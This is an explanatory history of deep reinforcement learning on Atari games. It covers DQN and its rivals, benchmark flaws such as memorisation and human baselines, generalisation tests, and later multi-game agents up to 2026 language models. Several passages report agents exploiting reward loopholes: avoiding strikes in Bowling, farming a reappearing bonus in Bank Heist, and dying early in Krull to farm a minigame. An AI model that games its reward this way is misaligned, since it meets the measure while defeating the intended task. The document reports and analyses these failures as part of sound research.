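Liang's group first added features for relative position. Earlier features recorded a colour in a particular tile, or two colours in two particular tiles. The new ones recorded, for example, a yellow pixel three tiles below a red one, anywhere on the screen. A convolutional network can do the same by sliding its filters across the image. The relative-position features alone raised the average score in *Pong* from −19.2, which means losing nearly every point, to 4.9. The group then added features that compare the current screen with the one five frames earlier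 to detect movement, much as DQN's stack of four images does. Finally, they grouped neighbouring pixels of the same colour into blobs and recorded the blobs' positions, a crude way of detecting objects. The final feature set, which they called Blob-PROST, has about 115 million possible features, most of which never occur.

The table puts both rivals beside the two versions of DQN in the seven games of the 2013 paper.

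| Game | 2013 DQN | UCT planner | Network trained on planner's moves | Linear learner with Blob-PROST | 2015 DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beam Rider* | 4,092 | 7,233 | 5,388 | 1,902 | 6,846 |
| *Breakout* | 168 | 406 | 215 | 47 | 401 |
| *Enduro* | 470 | 788 | 601 | 257 | 302 |
| *Pong* | 20 | 21 | 19 | 20 | 19 |
| *Q\*bert* | 1,952 | 18,850 | 13,189 | 6,947 | 10,596 |
| *Seaquest* | 1,705 | 3,257 | 2,701 | 1,664 | 5,286 |
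| *Space Invaders* | 581 | 2,354 | 670 | 723 | 1,976 |

The 2015 DQN, which had more training and a larger network, overtook Guo's network in four of these games. The linear learner beat the 2015 DQN only in *Pong* here, but came much closer to DQN's performance over all 49 games of the *Nature* article.

Liang and colleagues trained their learner 24 times on each game but lacked the computing resources to retrain DQN, so they compared against DeepMind's single published run. Their middle-scoring run beat DQN's score in 21 of the 49 games, and their best run in 32. The middle run passed DeepMind's mark of 75% of human level in 20 games and the best run in 34, compared with 29 for DQN. They judged their learner "likely slightly worse overall", which seems right. Taking the best of 24 runs overstates its performance, but DeepMind had also reported the best network found during each run.

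Machado and colleagues later made the comparison under equal conditions. They trained DQN five times and the linear learner 24 times on each of 60 games, and each method did better in the same number of games. The linear learner was much faster at first. After 10 million frames, or about 46 hours of play, DQN led in fewer than one game in five, and it caught up only after about 100 million frames. They attributed DQN's slowness partly to having to learn its own features, which Liang's group had written in advance. This accounts for some of the practice time that Lake and colleagues had criticised.

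Liang's results also complicate the *Frostbite* argument. That game was one of those in which the linear learner scored several times as much as DQN, even though it only summed weighted colour patterns and had no concept of an igloo either. DQN's poor score there is therefore better evidence of DQN's limits than of what the game requires.

The two studies suggest different reasons for DQN's success. Guo's group kept DeepMind's network but trained it on a different source of examples, and scores went up. The network could therefore represent much better play than Q-learning had found in 2013, which supports deep learning but counts against the trial-and-error part of the method. Liang's group kept a form of trial and error but replaced the network with fixed features, and scores fell little overall. So on Atari, most of what the network added was the ability to detect relative position, movement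 and simple objects.

However, Liang's group worked out the right features only after DQN had shown what was possible, and they had its design to copy. The blobs also suit Atari's flat patches of colour but would be much less useful in photographs, where convolutional networks were already successful. DQN's achievement was to learn equally good features by itself, and the later programs that far outperformed it, up to Agent57, kept the deep network.

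### Memorised moves and the choice of human

The original Atari 2600 has no source of random numbers, so a program can score well by memorising a sequence of moves. Hausknecht's group had shown this with networks that received only noise as input.

Some of ALE's creators then built the Brute, a program that only records every sequence of moves it has tried, with its score, and repeats the best one so far, occasionally making a random move in case that leads to a better one. In a 2015 comparison, the Brute outscored the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games. This was a problem for the benchmark, since nobody would call the Brute intelligent.

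Researchers had tried to prevent memorisation by varying the start of the game, but Machado and colleagues explain why this is not enough. The idle moves DeepMind added at the start change nothing in *Freeway*, for example. Starting from positions taken from human play varies the situation much more, but the emulator is just as predictable from then on, and programs like the Brute still do well.

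Their remedy was sticky actions, which give the emulator a 25% chance on every frame of repeating the previous action instead of the one the program has just chosen. This delays a new action by a third of a frame on average, less than six milliseconds. A player who watches the screen can adjust, but a memorised sequence soon goes wrong. Machado's group trained the Brute and DQN for 50 million frames with and without sticky actions.

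| Game | The Brute, normal | The Brute, sticky actions | DQN, normal | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Asterix* | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| *Beam Rider* | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| *Freeway* | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| *Seaquest* | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute's scores collapsed, while DQN's hardly changed. Machado's group found that DQN scored below earlier published results in only three of the 60 games: *Breakout*, *Gopher* and *Pong*. This is good evidence that DQN had learned to respond to the screen. It also fits DeepMind's test procedure, in which one move in twenty was random and would have disrupted a memorised sequence.

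Other changes to the rules did matter. Machado's group gave DQN all 18 actions in every game and did not tell it when it had lost a life. They averaged its last 100 training games over five separate runs, whereas DeepMind had tested the best network from one run. After 200 million frames, DQN scored 1,486 in *Seaquest* and 824 in *Space Invaders*, compared with 5,286 and 1,976 in the *Nature* paper. The comparison does not show how much of the drop each change caused. But DQN reached its highest score at the end of training in only 35 of the 60 games, so picking the best network along the way must have helped it in many of the others.

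The choice of human player affects the numbers even more. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, collected the world records for 58 Atari games from a website. On the usual scale, where random play is 0% and DeepMind's tester is 100%, the median record is about 4,400%. They proposed setting 100% at the world record instead.

They did not retrain DQN, but its scores from Machado's experiments put it at about half a percent on the new scale. Their main subject was Rainbow, a later program that adds six improvements to DQN and had a median of about 200% on the usual scale. On the new scale, Rainbow's published scores gave a median of 4.2%, which fell to 2.6% when they retrained it under the rules of Machado's group. Their own improved version, Rainbow-IQN, reached 3.1% with no limit on the length of a game, and beat the record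 in four games.

Toromanoff and colleagues also describe how the programs fell short. In *Bowling*, reward clipping makes a strike worth the same as a single pin, so the program learned to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one by one. In *River Raid*, it shot the fuel tanks for points instead of collecting them, and soon ran out of fuel. In *Bank Heist*, it found a bonus that kept reappearing and collected it until the game timed out.

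Time limits also distort scores. In easy games such as *Atlantis* and *Enduro*, a good program never dies, so its score depends mostly on when the researchers end the game. A 30-minute limit gives about six times the score of a five-minute limit. People set their records over several hours, so a program that has to stop after half an hour could not reach them however well it played.

Toromanoff's group call the usual baseline a beginner's, which is harsh because it came from a professional tester, although the tester had only two hours' practice at each game. A world record is also an extreme standard, because it is the best result of many enthusiasts, some of whom played one game for years. The records are consistent with the claim in *Nature*, which was about a level comparable to the tester's, but they refute any suggestion that DQN or its near descendants played Atari better than people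 can. Most of Larry Page's audience at TED would have understood "superhuman" in that second sense. Programs have since come much closer to the records. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) lists four later programs with medians between about 25% and 51% of the record, and one of the two best used 200 million frames, the same amount of play as DQN.

### Changing the game

All these scores come from programs trained and tested on the same version of a game. Schölkopf warned in 2015 that a program that learns only associations might fail if the characters looked or behaved differently, and Lake and colleagues wrote that a change of colours would have "devastating consequences" for DQN, but neither had run the experiment.

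In *Schema Networks* (2017), Kansky, Silver and colleagues trained programs on the standard version of *Breakout*, then tested them without further training on altered versions. All the researchers worked at Vicarious, a Californian AI company that was developing a different approach. The altered versions moved the paddle to a different height, added a wall in the middle of the screen, made half the bricks subtract points, or required the player to keep more than one ball in play. The deep learning program was A3C, which they considered the best of its family. They did not test DQN.

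Their own program, the schema network, learns small rules of cause and effect. Each rule links conditions that hold now, such as a ball next to a brick, to an event at the next moment, such as scoring a point. Several rules can predict the same event. To find the moves it needs, the program can work backwards from a reward through the rules that lead to it. Because the rules refer to neighbouring objects and not to places on the screen, they still hold when the experimenters move the paddle. Kansky and colleagues report that the schema network learned faster than A3C and coped better with every kind of change.

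But the schema network had a large advantage over DQN. It received a list of objects and their positions, and the researchers assumed that a separate vision system would find and track them. DQN had to find the objects from pixels, which is a large part of the problem. The experiment is good evidence that knowledge about objects carries over to altered games, but it doesn't show how a program could get that knowledge from the screen.

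Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of deep learning, drew a broader conclusion in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018). He disputed the best-known story about DQN, that it had realised that tunnelling was the best strategy in *Breakout*. Marcus argued that the program had no concept of a wall or a tunnel and had only learned what to do in particular situations. He cited A3C's failures on altered versions of *Breakout* as evidence that such learning is superficial.

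DQN's predicted values did rise as the tunnel neared completion, so its network was responding to something about the state of the wall. Marcus's point still holds, because a person with the concept of a wall can use it when the wall is somewhere else. Moving the wall is therefore a test that doesn't depend on what "concept" means. But Marcus's evidence came from A3C, a different program from the one that dug the tunnel, so it bears only indirectly on DQN.

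Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) tested DQN itself in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*. The original console had switches that changed a game's mode or difficulty, for example the traffic in *Freeway*. Machado's group had added these settings to ALE in 2017, so researchers could alter a game without writing a new one. Farebrother's group trained DQN on one version of a game, tested it on others, and found that it had specialised in the version it was trained on.

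They also showed that part of the problem could be fixed. Researchers who train networks on labelled images routinely guard against this kind of specialisation with methods such as dropout, which switches off random units during training, and a penalty on large weights. DeepMind had used neither in DQN. With them, DQN learned features that carried over better, and it needed less play to learn a new version when it started from the old network.

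*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) answers a possible defense of DQN, that an altered game may simply be harder and people would do worse at it too. Delfosse and colleagues changed Atari games in ways that should help a player who understands them, or at least do no harm, and tested programs that had learned the normal versions. They criticize deep reinforcement learning in general, not DeepMind's original networks. The scores below are for three programs.

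| Game and change | First program | Second program | Third program |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Freeway*, normal | 31 | 33 | 33 |
| *Freeway*, all cars black | 25 | 23 | 33 |
| *Freeway*, one random car stopped | 21 | 18 | 19 |
| *Freeway*, all cars stopped at the edge | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| *Frostbite*, normal | 301 | 278 | 290 |
| *Frostbite*, floes moved to easier positions | 9 | 11 | 4 |
| *Fishing Derby*, normal | 41 | 20 | −81 |
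| *Fishing Derby*, fish on different sides | −98 | 23 | −86 |

With every car in *Freeway* parked at the edge, the player only has to hold the joystick up. In the 2012 tests by Bellemare's group, holding it up, with an occasional random move, earned more than 20 points even in normal traffic. Two of the three programs scored nothing on the empty road. They had probably learned to move when the cars formed certain patterns, which never appeared.

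The *Frostbite* scores fell by 96% or more when the floes moved to easier places, and even in the normal game, none of the three programs scored more than 7% of what DeepMind's tester had scored ten years earlier. The damage varied, though. The first program gained from the empty road in *Freeway*, and the second did slightly better than usual in *Fishing Derby* after a change that ruined the first program's score. In *Breakout*, the first program scored 413 when Delfosse and colleagues coloured all the bricks red but only 4 when they coloured the paddle and the ball red, while the third scored 278 and 256. How brittle a skill is therefore depends on both the program and the change, and a single altered game is weak evidence about either.

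The best reply to these tests is that the programs were trained only to score well on fixed versions of the games. A network trained for weeks on one version of *Freeway* can earn points by exploiting any regularity in that version, so it gains nothing from learning rules that would also work on an empty road. Training on many variations would reward learning such rules. This is a fair explanation of the failures, but accepting it means accepting the critics' view that a high Atari score measures skill at one fixed game.

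## From one method to one network: attempts at a single game-playing agent, 2015 to 2026

If a network trained on one fixed game learns little beyond it, an obvious remedy is to train it on many games. One network that played dozens of games would be the single program Larry Page seemed to describe at TED in 2014, and it might also learn new games faster. Researchers began working on both goals in 2015, and they made much more progress on playing many games than on learning new ones quickly.

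### What went wrong with several games at once

The simplest approach is to use DQN's training method to train one network on several games. Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Actor-Mimic*, tried this on eight games. The network learned to play a few of them reasonably well, such as *Boxing* and *Enduro*. It made little or no progress in others, including *Breakout* and *Pong*, although a DQN trained on either game alone easily beats DeepMind's human tester. Giving each game its own final layers, so that the games shared only the convolutional filters, took much more computing and hardly improved the scores.

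DeepMind had the same trouble. In *Policy Distillation*, Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015) trained one DQN on *Freeway*, *Pong* and *Q\*bert*. Each game had its own replay memory and output layer, and training switched games after every episode. The network reached 83.5% of the level of three separate DQNs. In preliminary experiments with ten games, it did no better than chance on most of them. They blamed interference between the games, differences in the scale of rewards, and the instability of value learning itself.

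The scale problem arises because larger errors produce larger corrections, and errors tend to be larger where the values are larger. Reward clipping, which counts every gain as 1, removes only part of the difference, since some games give points far more often than others. With a discount of 0.99, a game that gives a point every five decisions has an average value of about 20, while one that gives a point every 500 decisions has an average value of about 0.2. An estimate that is 10% too low is then off by 2 in the first game and by 0.02 in the second. DQN's error clipping cuts the 2 to 1, which still leaves a fiftyfold gap, so the shared weights mostly change to suit the game with frequent points. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (Hessel, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) adds that nobody can set the right scale for each game beforehand, because the rewards a program collects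 change as it improves.

Training on the games one after another causes a different problem. A network that moves from *Pong* to *Seaquest* changes the weights it used for *Pong* and gets no new *Pong* examples to correct the damage. Specialists call this *catastrophic forgetting*. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, measured it on sets of ten games, drawn at random from those DQN plays at human level or better. They trained one network on the games in long stretches, sometimes returning to an earlier game. They scored each game from 0 (random play) to 1 (human level or above), so a perfect total was 10. With ordinary training the total stayed below 1, which means the network never learned to play more than one game at a time.

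Mixing the games during training avoids forgetting, much as experience replay mixes moments from one game, but the store of past play must then grow with the number of games. For this reason, Parisotto's group had to cut each game's memory from a million frames to 100,000.

### Copying trained networks

Both 2015 groups got round these problems by having a separate, ordinary DQN learn each game by trial and error. They then trained a new network, the *student*, to copy all of these teachers. Guo's group had done something similar in 2014 with a search program as the teacher.

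The student does not copy the teachers' Q-values directly, because their scales differ from game to game. It copies probabilities that a formula derives from them:

$$p(a) = \frac{e^{Q(a)/\tau}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(a')/\tau}}$$

The *temperature*, $\tau$, sets how strongly the formula favours the best action. Suppose a teacher values two actions at 5.00 and 5.02. With a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 49.5% and 50.5%, which barely shows the student which is better. With a temperature of 0.01, the setting that Rusu's group chose, they become 12% and 88%. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1 in every game, so no game dominates because of its scale. The targets also come from a finished network instead of the student's own changing estimates, which make Q-learning unstable.

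Rusu and colleagues compared training targets for the student network on four games. In *Breakout*, a student that copied the teacher's raw Q-values reached 34% of the teacher's score, while one that copied the sharpened probabilities reached 95%. Parisotto's group kept the temperature at 1, which leaves the probabilities unsharpened, and still got good results, so the change from values to probabilities probably matters more than the sharpening.

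The Actor-Mimic student network was the same size as a single DQN and learned eight games. Its performance levelled off after about 5 million frames per game, compared with up to 50 million for each teacher. Its best score was between 85% and 108% of the teacher's best in five games, about 64% in *Space Invaders*, 63% in *Crazy Climber* and 24% in *Seaquest*. Parisotto and colleagues describe this as close to expert level in seven of the eight games, which overstates the results in *Space Invaders* and *Crazy Climber*.

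Rusu's student learned ten games with a network four times the size of a DQN. On the harder test, which starts from positions in human play, it averaged 89.3% of its teachers' scores. It beat its teachers in five games, scoring over 50% more in *Seaquest*, but reached only 32% of its teacher's score in *Space Invaders*. Rusu and colleagues also found that students with one-fifteenth of a DQN's weights, each trained on a single game, matched their teachers on average across the ten games. A small DQN learning by itself does much worse. Playing Atari games well therefore seems to need a far smaller network than learning to do so from scratch.

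Within a year of the *Nature* article, researchers had one network playing several games, but it was a merger of separately trained programs. Rusu's ten-game student learned from 34,000 hours of its teachers' play, in addition to the weeks of practice used to train each teacher. It also needed a label for the current game to select the right output layer.

Rusu's group did not test whether their student could learn an eleventh game faster, but Parisotto's group ran a similar test. They trained a larger student on 13 games, removed its last layer, and started an ordinary DQN on a new game from the remaining weights. They compared it with a DQN of the same size that started from random weights.

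| New game | Random start, 2 million frames | Pretrained, 2 million frames | Random start, 10 million frames | Pretrained, 10 million frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Breakout* | 5 | 102 | 259 | 311 |
| *Video Pinball* | 8,549 | 25,821 | 11,893 | 123,337 |
| *Star Gunner* | 469 | 302 | 45,322 | 53,642 |
| *Krull* | 6,193 | 7,279 | 6,005 | 7,835 |
| *Road Runner* | 988 | 5,119 | 31,647 | 31,416 |
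| *Gopher* | 579 | 613 | 1,539 | 1,142 |
| *Robotank* | 7.0 | 4.5 | 34.0 | 23.0 |

Pretraining clearly helped in *Breakout* and *Video Pinball*. It also helped in *Star Gunner*, most of all when the student had learned to reproduce its teachers' internal features as well as their moves. That version scored 36,070 points after 5 million frames, compared with 1,508 for a network that started from random weights. Parisotto and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to track a ball from *Pong*, one of the 13 training games, and that this skill is useful in *Breakout* and *Video Pinball*. Pretraining hurt performance in *Robotank*, the only first-person 3D game in the set.

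Small differences in these scores mean little, because DQN's results swing widely during training. In *Gopher*, for example, the score of the network that started from random weights fell from 1,820 to 633 between 5 and 7 million frames. But the gap in *Breakout* after 2 million frames is too large to be noise, and is good evidence that experience of one game can speed up learning of a similar one.

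Pretraining could not help much on *Krull* because one of the game's several minigames, a spiderweb, gives very high rewards for jumping about almost at random. Whatever its starting weights, the DQN learned to die early in the opening minigame, run to the web and jump in a corner until the spider caught it.

### Keeping old games while learning new ones

A person does not need to relearn *Pong* after a month of *Seaquest*. Kirkpatrick's group tried to give a network some of this stability by protecting the weights that mattered for earlier games. After a stretch of training on game A, the program estimates how much a small change in each weight would disturb the network's output. While it learns game B, it minimises

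$$E + \frac{\lambda}{2}\left(F_1 d_1^2 + F_2 d_2^2 + \dots\right)$$

Here $E$ is the error on the new game, $d_1$ is how far the first weight has moved from its value at the end of game A, $F_1$ is that weight's estimated importance, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old game counts. Every other weight has a term of the same kind. These terms act like springs that pull the weights back to their old values, with stiffer springs on the important ones. The penalty for moving a weight with an importance of 100 is a hundred times the penalty for moving one with an importance of 1 by the same amount. A large network can usually play a game well with many different settings of its weights, so there is a fair chance that one of them suits both games.

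With this protection, one network learned to play several of the ten games by playing them. It had some help from a separate replay memory and a few separate weights for each game, and from a component that identified the game on the screen. Giving the network the correct label improved the results only modestly. These experiments tested whether the network kept old skills, so they don't show whether experience with ten games makes the next one easier to learn. Kirkpatrick and colleagues, who included Hassabis, called the lack of methods for learning tasks in sequence "a key barrier" to artificial general intelligence, and the *Nature* article had left that problem unsolved.

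A few months earlier, Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016) had taken a more drastic approach in *Progressive Neural Networks*, leaving the old weights unchanged. Their program trains one network, called a *column*, on the first game and then freezes it. For the next game it adds a column with random initial weights, whose layers also receive the outputs of the frozen column's layers. The new column can use these outputs or ignore them. Each later game adds another column that receives output from all the earlier ones. Every column learns from its own play using A3C, which trains faster than DQN.

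After training columns on *Pong*, *River Raid* and *Seaquest*, the group tested them on 12 other games. They compared average scores over all of training, so a program that learned faster could rate higher even if its final score was no better. They set the score of a network trained from scratch at 100%.

| Way of learning the new game | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain only the output layer of an old network | 41% | 21% |
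| Retrain the whole of an old network | 133% | 110% |
| New column beside a frozen column with random weights | 96% | 95% |
| New column beside one trained column | 132% | 112% |
| New column beside two trained columns | 140% | 111% |
| New column beside three trained columns | 141% | 116% |

Training on earlier games helped in eight of the 12 new games and hurt in two. Retraining an entire old network helped in only five, although it did about as well on average, and it makes the network lose its ability to play the old game. Replacing a trained network's last layer, a routine way to reuse networks in image research, did far worse here than training from scratch.

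The gains were modest and came from the best three of 25 runs. They were much larger when the new game was an altered version of *Pong*, with a median of 169% for two columns. When the group flipped the picture from left to right, the network reused its filters for detecting the ball and paddle but had to relearn the layer that turns their positions into moves. On the 12 different games, transfer was best when the new column combined old filters with new ones, and worst when it relied entirely on the old ones. The group suggests that borrowed filters can be good enough for mediocre play and so make the network less likely to learn anything better.

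Progressive networks cannot forget earlier games, but they need a lot of memory because the number of weights grows with the square of the number of games. Somebody also has to specify the game so that the program can choose a column. The result is closer to a growing set of linked networks than to a single network.

### Putting every game on the same scale

In 2018, Hessel's group produced the first convincing case of one network that learned many games by its own play. They started from IMPALA, a DeepMind program in which many copies play at once and send their experience to one central network. IMPALA learns action probabilities directly, alongside an estimate of future reward. One IMPALA network trained on all 57 games of the usual Atari set had a median score of 59.7% of the human level.

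They added Pop-Art, the rescaling method that had taught a single-game program to hunt ghosts in *Ms. Pac-Man*, and kept separate statistics for each game. For every game the program tracks the average $\mu$ and the spread $\sigma$ of the returns, then trains its estimate towards

$$\frac{G - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $G$ is the return. If one game averages 2,500 points with a spread of 500, a return of 3,000 becomes 1. If another averages 10 with a spread of 4, a return of 14 also becomes 1, so the two games push on the shared weights equally hard. The average and spread shift as the program improves, which would change the meaning of every estimate, so the program adjusts its last layer at the same moment to keep each prediction the same in points. Suppose the average moves from 50 to 60 and the spread from 10 to 20. A rescaled estimate of 1 meant 60 points before the shift, and the adjusted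 layer now produces 0, which again means 60 points.

| Median over 57 games | IMPALA | IMPALA with Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped rewards | 59.7% | 110.7% |
| Clipped rewards, starting positions from human play | 28.5% | 101.5% |
| Real scores as rewards | 0.3% | 107.0% |

Differences in scale can badly hurt learning. The last row shows that without clipping or rescaling, the network learned nothing in at least half of the games. Hessel's group also tried separate reward estimates for each game without rescaling them. This did slightly worse than plain IMPALA, so the improvement came from the rescaling.

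During testing, the network got no label identifying the game and had to recognise it from the screen. It learned from 11.4 billion frames, the same total as 57 separate DQNs, and outperformed DQN after two and a half days of training. The frame count covers only one training run, but the group ran 24 in parallel to find good settings. The median of 110% also doesn't show how the network did on its worst games, which was true of the medians for Agent57's predecessors as well.

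With these reservations, Hessel and colleagues had built the agent Page seemed to describe four years earlier. They did not test it on Atari games it had never played, so whether its learning would transfer to new games remained unknown. Training one agent on many games still produced worse results than training separately on each, and two years later DeepMind went back to separate training with Agent57, which learned each game from scratch.

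### Learning from recordings with transformers

By 2022, researchers were applying the methods behind language models to games. A *transformer*, the network design that most language models use, learns to predict the next item in a sequence. The items can be words, image patches or joystick moves. In May 2022, two groups at Google published transformers that played many Atari games and had been trained on recorded play instead of their own.

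Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, used recordings of DQN in training, from its first clumsy games to its best. They covered 41 games and 4.1 billion decisions. Each sequence contained patches of the screen, the total reward still to come, the action and the immediate reward, and the network learned to predict the last three. A network trained this way imitates bad play as readily as good play. To get good play out of it, the program first picks a high but plausible future reward $R$, then the action that the network expects to go with it. It weights each possible $R$ by adding a bonus to its log-probability:

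$$\log P(R) + 10 \times \frac{R - R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}} - R_{\text{low}}}$$

The rewards run from −20 to 100, so raising $R$ by 12 multiplies its weight by about 2.7. The network therefore favors high scores, but not ones it predicts cannot be reached from the current screen.

The largest version of the network, with 200 million weights, averaged 126% of human level over the middle half of its results, while the recorded play it learned from averaged 101%. It beat a similar network that only imitated the recordings in 31 of 41 games. Networks trained on a single game still did better. The choice of games also favored the network, since Lee's group used only those in which DQN clearly beats random play, which excluded *Montezuma's Revenge*. The group trained each model only once.

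To test transfer, they set aside five games, *Alien*, *Ms. Pac-Man*, *Pong*, *Space Invaders* and *Star Gunner*, and gave the trained network 1% of the recorded play from each, a million decisions or about 18 hours. The transformer did best of the methods they compared, and every method trained on the 41 games beat a Q-learning program trained from scratch on the same recordings. This is better evidence of transfer than the mixed results of 2015 and 2016. But the recordings of each new game came from a DQN that had already practised it for weeks. The experiment shows that a network can learn a new game quickly from another agent's recorded experience, which is easier than collecting that experience itself.

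The other transformer was Gato, which Reed, Żołna and colleagues at DeepMind described in *A Generalist Agent* (2022). It uses one set of 1.2 billion weights to play Atari games, caption images, hold simple conversations and stack blocks with a robot arm. Reed's group converted the data from all these tasks into sequences of numbered items and trained the network to predict the next word or action. For the games and the robots, the examples came from specialist programs that had mostly learned by reinforcement learning, and the group used only episodes that earned at least 80% of the specialist's best sustained score. During testing, Gato first received part of a successful demonstration to identify the task.

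Gato scored more than half as well as its teachers on more than 450 of 604 tasks. It reached average human scores in 23 Atari games and more than twice the human score in 11. A network of the same size trained only on Atari reached human level in 44 of 51 games, and in the other seven the teachers had not reached it either. At this size, training on many kinds of tasks therefore made Gato considerably worse at Atari, although Reed and colleagues expected larger networks to narrow the gap.

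Reed's group also withheld four tasks to test transfer, including *Boxing*, a game in which DQN had far outscored the human tester. When they trained a smaller version of Gato on a limited number of *Boxing* demonstrations, its earlier training did not help, and a network that started from random weights seemed to do better. The group thought the game looked too different from everything else in the data. Earlier training did help with a robot arm. Every stacking example in that training showed the arm placing a red block on a blue one. After 500 demonstrations of a new task, blue on green, Gato succeeded 60% of the time, while a network trained only on those demonstrations succeeded once in 200 attempts.

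Transfer in these experiments was strongest when the new task looked and worked like the old ones, as with the robot's blocks or with *Pong* and *Breakout*. Transfer is hard to find among Atari games because the designers of each game invented its pictures and rules more or less from scratch.

### What DQN passed on, and language models

Researchers used DQN mainly as a teacher and a source of data in these attempts to build a single network. The student networks of 2015 learned to copy trained DQNs, and Lee's transformer learned entirely from recordings of DQN play. Researchers also kept DeepMind's test and its human-normalised scores, and often its reward clipping.

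Most later attempts at a single game-playing agent dropped Q-learning, the part of DQN that coped worst with more games and larger networks. Lee and colleagues found that a Q-learning program trained on the same recordings as their transformer did not improve with size, and its larger versions did much worse on new games, whereas larger transformers did better on both the training games and new ones. Kirkpatrick's network is the main exception. It learned several games with a version of Q-learning, but it needed protected weights and a memory for each game.

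The most general AI systems of 2026 are language models, which developers train to predict text and then refine by reinforcement learning. Their breadth comes mostly from the text. A language model has learned about keys and doors from text before it plays a game, whereas DQN started *Montezuma's Revenge* with no prior knowledge. Atari contributed indirectly to the refining stage, through 2017 experiments in which programs learned to play from human preferences.

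Some of the old difficulty with training on several tasks remains. *SEAgent* (2025) describes a program that learns to operate ordinary computer software. When its developers used reinforcement learning to train one model on several applications at once, it did worse than specialists trained on one application each. They therefore trained the specialists first, trained a single model on examples of successful runs, and then let that model practise on all the applications. It outperformed both the directly trained model and the specialists combined. Rusu's and Parisotto's groups had also copied specialist DQNs into one network ten years earlier, but here the single model went on to surpass the specialists through its own practice.

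Learning a new game while playing it is a harder test than any of these. Reed's group had hoped that Gato could learn a new task from a demonstration in its input, without any change to its weights, but the input held only 1,024 items, too few for a useful demonstration. Later language models accept far longer inputs and can learn in this way from a record of their own earlier moves. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests this ability with unfamiliar games, all of which people can solve. At launch, the foundation's best score for any leading model was 0.50%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. It scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its input. The foundation uses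 the 62.7% score for comparison with other models. The gap between the two scores suggests that learning a game while playing it depends a good deal on how well a program keeps track of what it has already tried.
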